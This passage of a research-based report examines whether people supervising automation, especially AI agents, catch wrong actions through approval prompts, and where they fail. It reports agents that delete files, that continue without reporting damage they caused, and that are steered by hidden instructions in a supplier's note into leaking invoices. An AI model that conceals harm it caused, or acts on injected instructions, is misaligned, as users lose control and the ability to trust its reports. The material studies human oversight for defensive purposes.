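The day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the update was adequate, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Gizmodo reported that one concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse it. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or about 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers watch the road more closely.

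### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since turned their attention to Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that also requires constant supervision. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the system's name after regulators and car experts complained that the original was misleading. According to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026), NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 into 58 incidents in which Teslas using the technology reportedly broke traffic laws.

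A separate investigation covers 3.2 million cars and concerns crashes in fog and other poor visibility, where the system failed to alert drivers to take over. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to a stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) plans to examine how well Tesla's updated software detects that its view has deteriorated and what warning it gives the driver. Drivers can't rely on such a warning if the system doesn't detect its own failure, and people using an AI agent have the same problem when it fails silently.

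In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas without a recall because it had found little danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Responsibility for a crash can be hard to assign. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reported that federal investigators found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

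### How far drivers resemble people using agents

The field studies compared partial automation with manual driving, not with following a satnav. They therefore show how people behave once a machine acts for them, but not whether trusting a machine's directions led drivers to trust its steering.

Drivers may die if they ignore the road, so they have far more to lose than most people using an agent. A traveller who ignores her booking agent, for example, may have to buy another ticket. Drivers were still distracted, so high stakes don't guarantee attention. Training doesn't guarantee it either, since the Volvo drivers had each received about 90 minutes of it. Drivers may get distracted partly because nothing goes wrong on most trips, and the same will be true of most bookings.

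A driver, like a pilot, may have only seconds to act, while the traveller may have days. A driver who looks up can see the lorry ahead, but the traveller has to open an email or an app to see the wrong date, and after a silent failure there may be no email. She might discover the error only at the airport.

The attention reminders are the part of driving most like an approval prompt, since both interrupt a person and require a small response. But Tesla's reminder only checked that the driver was there, so she could satisfy it by nudging the wheel without looking at the road. With an approval prompt, the user has to judge whether a particular action is right, and if she clicks "allow" without reading, she can approve one that is wrong.

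## Do people stop a wrong action when an agent asks for approval?

In experiments published in 2026, people who saw ordinary approval prompts stopped 14% to 60% of the actions they had reason to refuse. In one of those experiments, people who saw a more informative prompt stopped 76%. The results depend on how often something was wrong, what the prompt showed, and whether approving was a person's main task or an interruption.

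### Phone permissions and security warnings

Phones asked for permission long before agents did. In 2012, anyone installing an Android app saw a list of what it could do, such as send text messages that cost money, and could cancel the installation. Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. Only 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42% did not know that permissions existed, according to slides by Egelman (2012). Of the survey respondents, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

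In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they looked at permissions, almost exactly the share who did so in the laboratory, so people seem to have described at least this habit honestly.

Seeing the same kind of warning repeatedly makes people pay less attention to it, an effect psychologists call *habituation*. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) covers research by Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and Jeff Jenkins, who measured this with brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week, although it partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed permission warnings when installing apps on their phones. Attention declined more slowly when the warnings changed in appearance.

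An Android user in 2012 saw one permission screen per app, but a person working with an agent may see dozens of approval prompts in an afternoon and so has far more opportunity to become habituated to them. But each approval prompt concerns one action, and "Buy a $25 lounge pass" is easier to judge than a list of everything an app might do.

### Supervising an assistant for a simulated day

Students who used OpenClaw wanted the chance to approve an email before the agent sent it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recorded how people used that chance over a whole day of actions. The 113 participants, US residents who did not work in the software industry, supervised a scripted assistant as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans.

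The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages. Every participant saw the same descriptions of the actions, but Yan varied how the assistant got permission:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action themselves.
- 44 people had help from an AI model, which let eight of the necessary actions go ahead and left the other ten actions to them. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach.
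- 35 people first wrote four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask them first or never do it. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

The table shows how often people approved each kind of overreach when a prompt asked them about it.

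| Overreach | Asked about everything | Asked after the model's review | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
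| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who were asked about every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the overreach, so they could usually tell the two apart. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Even so, about a third of them let the assistant read their private messages, which none of the day's tasks required.

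Rules written in advance were meant to settle such questions, but participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four of theirs. Yan argues that this option looks like a cautious compromise but only postpones the decision until the assistant asks. Participants had some reason to choose it, since a rule against deleting anything would have protected the timesheet but also stopped the assistant from deleting a duplicate itinerary that the user wanted removed.

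The case for asking was weaker with private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the day's tasks. Only ten people chose "never" and 23 chose to be asked, but they did not know what the assistant would request later.

The 67% covers only the overreach that people were asked to approve. People who strongly objected to an assistant reading their messages could have blocked it with a "never" rule, which would leave more permissive people answering the prompts. That cannot explain the whole difference, because 60% of all overreach in this group still went ahead, compared with 40% among people who were asked about everything. The 60% includes actions that rules blocked or allowed automatically in the total. Having set some rules may have made people feel safer approving the rest, but the experiment did not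 test this.

Some people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants said how an assistant should handle similar situations. People in the rule-writing group who had answered "never" later received 56 prompts about the matching actions and approved 24 of them. Some may have had good reasons to reconsider once they saw the details, but their earlier answers were still a poor guide to what they let the assistant do.

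All three groups, including the one that let the most overreach through, reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them.

The simulation involved no real accounts or money and took about 11 minutes, so participants had little reason to worry about a wasted $25. The groups were also not fully random, because Yan assigned the initial participants at random but later recruited more only for the rule-writing group. Among the 94 people in the initial sample, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those asked about everything, compared with 20 points in the full sample. The result therefore doesn't depend on the later recruits, although the initial sample included only 16 rule-writers. The difference between the rule-writers and the group helped by a model is less certain, because it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected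 for multiple comparisons.

Some participants may have welcomed the extra actions. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, whether or not it was useful. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport. Without that call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the groups stay in the same order. A traveller might also welcome the insurance. The 40% therefore measures how often people allowed something they hadn't asked for, and some of those approvals were probably sensible.

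### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test in which the wrong action was clearly harmful. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers to use the agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

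Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve it.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

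Differences between testers may also explain part of the decline. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and people who saw it late. Unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, those who got through 50 prompts beforehand may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The study setting could have made the testers either more or less careful than usual. People usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. But these testers were working in an environment built for the study, where a person can reasonably approve a command they would refuse on their own computer.

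Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a low figure. It reported the test while announcing that an automated check would replace most approval prompts by default in Claude Code, a change it later extended to most Claude apps. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, so a low figure for people strengthened the case for using it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests wear people down, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

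A human reviewer can do better than the average tester. Anthropic acknowledges this in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describing the automated check as "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that people using Claude Code for their own work approve 97% of its permission prompts. It had earlier reported 93%. Anthropic suggests that the rate is this high because many users click by reflex, but it could also be this high if users checked each prompt carefully and nearly all the actions were harmless.

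Two users can approve the same share of an agent's requests but differ in how many damaging actions they stop. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and five of the actions would do damage. One user refuses all five, along with 25 harmless actions that she wants done differently. Another refuses 30 harmless actions and approves all five damaging ones. Both have approved 97% of the requests. Researchers can tell these users apart only if they know which actions were dangerous, and they can know this by planting a dangerous command themselves.

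Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts work, so they are evidently willing to refuse some things. But a plan describes a whole approach, which gives users more to disagree with than a routine command does, and they may reject it because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. A high rejection rate also doesn't mean that people reject the right plans. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones.

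The settings people choose are better evidence that they find prompts tiresome. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users deliberately chose to stop reviewing actions, which is different from failing to read a prompt.

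Software professionals report mixed habits when agents ask for permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default, with some giving more than one answer. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another gave every request attention and found it exhausting.

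In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain more control of the computer. If Anthropic's testers had done the same, far more than 14% of them should have noticed a clearly dangerous command. The testers may have been less careful than these professionals, or the professionals may check less than they think. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

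### Why independent experiments found more vigilance

People did much better in a smaller experiment by researchers unconnected with Anthropic. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media for *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each reviewed 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchases, and six broke the user's instructions.

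Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the legitimate ones. Other groups saw more information and approved fewer unsafe requests, down to 24% with the most successful design.

The table compares people who had only ordinary prompts to go on.

| Experiment | What people reviewed | Wrong actions stopped |
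|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coding session with one dangerous command | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 12 requests, 6 of them unsafe | 45% |
| Yan | 18 actions, 7 of them overreach | 60% |

A likely reason for the difference is how often the requests contained a problem. A reviewer who sees a problem in every second request has good reason to read the next one. Anthropic's testers could read dozens of prompts and find nothing wrong, so reading each one carefully seemed pointless. They also had a coding task to finish, while reviewing was the whole task in the other two experiments. The 1993 flight simulations showed a similar difference between people who only monitored and people who also had to fly.

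The experiments can't prove this explanation because they also used different tasks and different kinds of people, and the overreach in Yan's experiment was often harmless. Hossain and colleagues had only 20 people per group and did not register their analysis in advance. But if the explanation is right, the low figure is probably closer to what happens at home, where an agent may go months between serious mistakes.

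People do even worse when they have to notice a compromised agent for themselves. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of people sensed anything was wrong, and 25% did when an alert interrupted their work.

### When reading the prompt isn't enough

A person can read every word of an approval prompt and still approve the wrong action. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send only the totals to the company's auditor. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor.

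The user trusts the auditor, the file has an ordinary name, and she did ask the agent to send something. The action is wrong because of how the agent created the file, several steps earlier. Paying more attention would not help her catch the problem unless she opened the file. The traveller whose prompt reads "Flight to Lisbon for the wedding, £142" has the same difficulty, because the prompt leaves out the date.

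Programmers face this problem often, because a short command can set off a long series of changes. One professional interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action expecting one result, but the agent did something else.

### Reports of lost and damaged files

Real cases show what can happen when approval fails, but not how often it fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from people using coding agents. Of the 290 reports, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, and the rest described security weaknesses or demonstrated attacks.

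The researchers identified the user's review, or lack of it, as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the agent asked but didn't make clear what the action would do to the user's files. A few reports involved both.

These figures suggest that approval more often fails because people have turned it off than because a prompt misleads them. Zhong and colleagues link the two, arguing that users decide to allow everything because they face so many prompts with so little useful information. One person switched off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

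Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome was known, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover. Where the reports recorded how an agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases. Most people in these reports noticed the damage immediately, but a user who approves an action without understanding it can't count on the agent to report the damage afterwards.

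Public reports are a biased sample. People who lose a project may complain about it online, but few will post about a bad command they read and refused. The reports therefore leave out most of the occasions when approval worked. They also can't show whether people who turned approval prompts off suffered more damage than people who kept them, because nobody knows how many users were in each group.

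### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Some agents ask for approval at certain points and also let people watch them work and step in. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 22 people watched and stepped in on websites with *dark patterns*, designs that manipulate visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. Each of 16 mock websites contained one, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data or an unrequested item in the shopping basket.

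Every participant completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, on the other eight. For the supervised tasks, they watched recordings of Operator at work. They could pause a recording, approve the agent's actions by letting it continue, or skip it if they disagreed. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

Supervision helped overall. Averaged across the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 85% of the time when they supervised the agent and 72% of the time when they worked alone. They did better with the agent on ten tasks, equally well on four and worse on two. (The researchers' own summary gives a more favourable count, with improvement on 14 tasks.)

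Some of the good results came from Operator itself. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks, so a person who let the recording play would usually get a good result. In the other five tasks, it stopped and asked the user to decide. Those five were also the hardest for people working alone, and supervisors still often made the wrong choice when asked.

| Manipulation in the five tasks | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
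|---|---|---|
| Undesirable setting already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

In the remaining 11 tasks, supervisors avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the individual figures are rough. The pattern is still a problem for agents that hand difficult decisions to the user, because the user may find them difficult too.

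Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without recognising it. They tended to stop the whole task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, which protected them but left the task unfinished. They reported noticing nothing manipulative 66% of the time when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to *attentional tunnelling*, in which people concentrate so closely on one thing that they miss what surrounds it. Several supervisors looked only at the product Operator had chosen. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the website and realised they might be too small. Eight participants also had trouble keeping up with a screen that showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and 13 had to guess why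 the agent had made a choice.

An approval prompt usually shows one proposed action and none of the alternatives. A traveller may approve a £142 flight without learning that the airline had an earlier one for £95, which she would have seen if she had booked for herself.

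## Does experience with an agent make people check more or less?

The experiments on approval prompts lasted minutes or hours, but people may use the same agent for months. Most of the evidence on how their supervision changes over that time comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily. As programmers gain experience, they more often let the agent act without asking, but they also interrupt it more often.

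### More auto-approve and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

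One interpretation is that experienced users become complacent. They have seen the agent succeed hundreds of times, so they turn off approval prompts, stop watching, and interrupt only when trouble is obvious. Anthropic favours another interpretation, that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and watch for trouble. On this view, good supervision means being able to step in when it matters.

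The rise in interruptions is the main evidence for active watching, but interruptions could rise even if experienced users stopped no more mistakes than before. Users on auto-approve have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have refused at a prompt. People also interrupt for many reasons. When Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% came because the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step personally.

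Experienced users may also hand over more work per turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude took about 5 actions per instruction when the user seemed a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed an expert. Task expertise is different from long experience with an agent, but if new and long-standing users differed in the same way, new users would interrupt once every 100 actions and long-standing users once every 133. Long-standing users would then be interrupting more turns but a smaller share of actions.

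The people with 750 sessions were also unusual. The study covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 by its publication in February averaged about five sessions a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably left by then, and those who stayed may have taken on harder tasks, which need more human input. Because Claude Code asked about every action by default, some of the rise in auto-approve may just come from people finding the setting they wanted. Later figures won't be comparable, because Anthropic has since replaced most of those prompts with an automated check.

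Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Stepping in less may have been a sensible response to the agent's improvement.

### What data would settle it

Like approval rates, interruption rates don't show which actions were wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors in an agent's work. They also suggest tracking how long people spend on reviews and how often they overrule the agent as its work becomes more complex.

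To learn whether experienced users are watching well or have become complacent, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and track how many planted errors they catch. Users who are watching well should catch at least as many as they did when they were new, and spend longer on complicated work. Complacent users should catch fewer and interrupt mostly after obvious problems. Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a test with 1,053 testers, but the published results don't compare new users of agents with experienced ones.

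*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, partly tests whether people who give agents more autonomy make up for the missing approvals by supervising them in other ways. It found no sign that they do. Developers who granted more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review when the agent did ask, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access.

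Of these developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%). Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky command, though risky commands may be rarer. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the rest it was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance.

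Developers who knew about past failures weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review. The developers reported their own behavior at a single point in time, so the data can't show how any of them changed.

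### Reviewers who approved more and commented less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares each reviewer's earlier reviews of coding agents' work with their later ones. The agents submitted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that a person reviews before they become part of it. The study covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these requests on the code-sharing site GitHub during seven months of 2025.

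Approvals of agent-written changes rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. About half the reviewers became more likely to approve and 28% became less likely. Comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approvals of changes written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

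Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, since reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That inference is weak because better code would also raise approvals and reduce comments, as reviewers who find fewer faults have less to write about. The agents were updated during 2025, and the researchers didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. Approvals did track each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against better code as the only explanation, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

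Later reviews also came a median of 13.5 hours after submission, up from 3.9. The reviewers may have had longer queues, and people in the flight simulations also missed more when they had other work to do.

### Programmers and a mistake that passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task and made a mistake planted by the researchers in each of the other two. One mistake caused the required tests to fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. The other was a silent failure, meaning that the tests didn't catch it. The order varied between participants, who knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

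In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example provided would not reveal the error, but a user could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent failures with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed the mistake as when they fixed it. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught the mistake, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they had not.

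People who often handed multi-step tasks to AI fixed no more silent failures than people who rarely did. The share fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced programmers. Those percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and a sample of 36 could be too small to detect a modest benefit from experience with agents. Still, the result does not support Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users may have sharper instincts about when to step in.

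In 65 of the 71 cases where participants failed, they did at least one check beyond the required tests. In 23 of those 65, the check was too general to help, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five cases, the participant produced a result that exposed the mistake but didn't see what it meant. The table shows how far participants got in each round.

| Silent failures where participants... | Round 1 | Round 2 |
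|---|---|---|
| Did any extra check | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the mistake | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the mistake | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then checked about as often as before, and average confidence barely changed, but they recognised far more of the mistakes. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, though practice could also have helped. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions", which users of an ordinary agent have less reason to suspect.

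A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. When the silent failure came in the next task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for the task, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive. If it holds up, one success after a failure could be enough to make people less careful again. Users of an agent that seldom fails visibly would then have little reason to check its work closely.

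### What repeated approval means

Salerno and colleagues argue that when people repeatedly approve an agent's requests, fatigue, habit and deadlines can all produce a record that looks like growing trust. In their survey of software professionals, about a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were so alike that "I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said he would read none of it and ship it if it ran.

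In the same survey, 57% said they were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its maker, and 32% said they supervised less closely once an agent had proved reliable. But 69% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works. Many of the same people may be watching the agent's work while paying little attention to its permission requests, so the survey isn't evidence for either reading of Anthropic's data over the other.

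### Does supervising an agent wear away the skill it requires?

Lost skills take longer to recover than lapsed attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they think people lose skills they stop practising. For someone who supervises an agent, these skills include knowing the subject, following what the agent is doing and thinking critically about it.

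Mitchell and colleagues add that poor supervision can affect the agent. Companies may use approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If a tired user approves whatever sounds confident, her approvals reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version becomes harder to supervise.

The evidence includes research on skills fading with automation and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot. In interviews, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was right if it passed its tests. Experts relied too much on AI when they worked slightly outside their field, as when a programmer used an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

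This evidence supports parts of the argument better than the whole. Lower brain connectivity while a chatbot helps with an essay doesn't show a lasting loss of ability. The developers' shortcuts show poor checking, which could come from haste as easily as from lost skill. Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers caught more silent failures, which supports the premise that supervision requires skill, but they didn't test whether using agents had reduced anyone's skill. One interviewee did say their own coding was "getting rusty". Some of Anthropic's own engineers worry about becoming less able to supervise Claude's work, while others welcome the chance to think at a higher level.

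The skill people need to direct an agent well may also differ from the one the agent takes over. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, people who seemed to be novices at the task reached a clearly verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for everyone from intermediate level up. Having a coding job mattered much less. An accountant who knows which rules a program must apply can direct an agent well without being able to write the program. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, partly by noting whether the user corrected the agent or the other way round, so the two measures aren't independent. The success rate also doesn't measure how often users caught the agent's errors.

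Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to keep up. The tasks do differ, but the improvement between rounds in the Python experiment suggests that people can adapt when they learn the results of their work.

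Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that people need the same fading skills to use an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. To those who think well-aligned agents will make supervision unnecessary, they reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, while safety rules already depend on human supervision. They add that training an agent on people's preferences can't fix the problem if people prefer answers that make them less sceptical.

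### What may not carry over to consumers

Agents have spread beyond programming, but mostly to other kinds of work. In Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork*, which covers an agent for office tasks, business processes account for about a third of use, software development for 8.7%, and personal assistance for 3.8%.

No study here follows consumers long enough to show whether they come to check more or less. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, students spent 25 to 30 minutes on tasks with OpenClaw. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examines Reddit posts from OpenClaw's first few months, but its data don't show which posts came from the same person. It recommends interviews or diary studies that follow individual users.

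Programmers have better ways to check an agent's work, such as running code, comparing versions and reviewing a change before releasing it. The traveller from Manchester can't test an email to the couple before her agent sends it. Anthropic warns that the move from approving actions to watching the agent may be slower or different where checking is harder. If the traveller uses an agent only for four flights a year, she also won't build up the habits of someone who uses one five times a day, although an agent that handles her email could give her that much practice within weeks.

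Skill loss may matter less to her, since booking fewer trips herself won't make her forget the date of the wedding. But she could stop remembering such dates if she also lets the agent manage her calendar and gets used to asking it where she has to be.

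## When is it reasonable not to check?

A programmer who stops reading an agent's requests may be careless, or may have learned that reading them isn't worth the time. To tell which, we need some idea of how much checking would be right. Critics have argued since 2000 that researchers and accident investigators often call people complacent without a standard for this.

### A missed failure proves little by itself

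Someone with several things to watch has to decide how often to look at each. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argue that she is complacent only if she looks at the automated system less often than an ideal monitor in her position would, and that even an ideal monitor misses things.

Suppose a night guard checks each of a dozen doors every 20 minutes, and no better round is possible. A burglar who needs five minutes to get through a door will still escape notice about three times in four, so a missed break-in would not show that the guard was complacent.

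Moray and Inagaki wrote that to call someone complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation consultancy, quotes the passage. A person can also look often enough and still miss a problem. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation-safety encyclopedia, notes that detection depends partly on how clearly the signal stands out and how much evidence a person wants before acting.

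*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to calculate the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, by assigning a penalty to each way of doing so. People with constant, highly reliable automation incurred a higher penalty than necessary, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Surprisingly, the best strategy in this model was also the same however reliable the automation was. Whether someone counts as complacent therefore depends heavily on what the model includes.

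### A label or an explanation?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a broader attack in *Human factors and folk models*, using complacency as their main example of a *folk model*, an everyday idea that seems to explain behaviour but only renames it. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking it into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. SKYbrary lists seven phrases that writers have used to define complacency, including "overconfidence", "self-satisfaction" and "low index of suspicion", but none of them describes how a person comes to miss a warning.

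In May 2015, a British railway track team near Doncaster walked back from a job while trains were still running, and nothing happened. After lunch they did it again and had a near miss. According to Aerossurance, the whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. But the useful part of the explanation is that the earlier walk had gone well, and the word "complacency" adds nothing to that. Britain's rail accident investigators nevertheless found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined going back to 2005.

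Parasuraman and Manzey answered the critics in their 2010 review by defining complacency in terms of behaviour. In their definition, a person monitors an automated system less often than some standard requires, and this affects the system's performance. They explained complacency by competition for attention. In the 1993 flight simulations, people caught nearly all the failures when they had nothing else to do. If they had missed as many as they did when busy with other tasks, that would have counted against the explanation.

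That is a good answer to the charge that nobody could prove the idea wrong, at least for laboratory research. It helps less with accident reports, whose writers often have no record of where a person was looking. It also leaves open what the standard should be. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring", so the field's own definitions now include the idea of an optimum. The experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had an unusually clear standard, the readings a person needed to verify a diagnosis. But it required a full check every time, and the effort of a full check can outweigh the benefit.

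### A rule that includes the cost of checking

Checking is worthwhile when it saves more on average than it costs:

check if p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking reveals the mistake, *L* is the loss if the mistake goes through, and *c* is the cost of checking.

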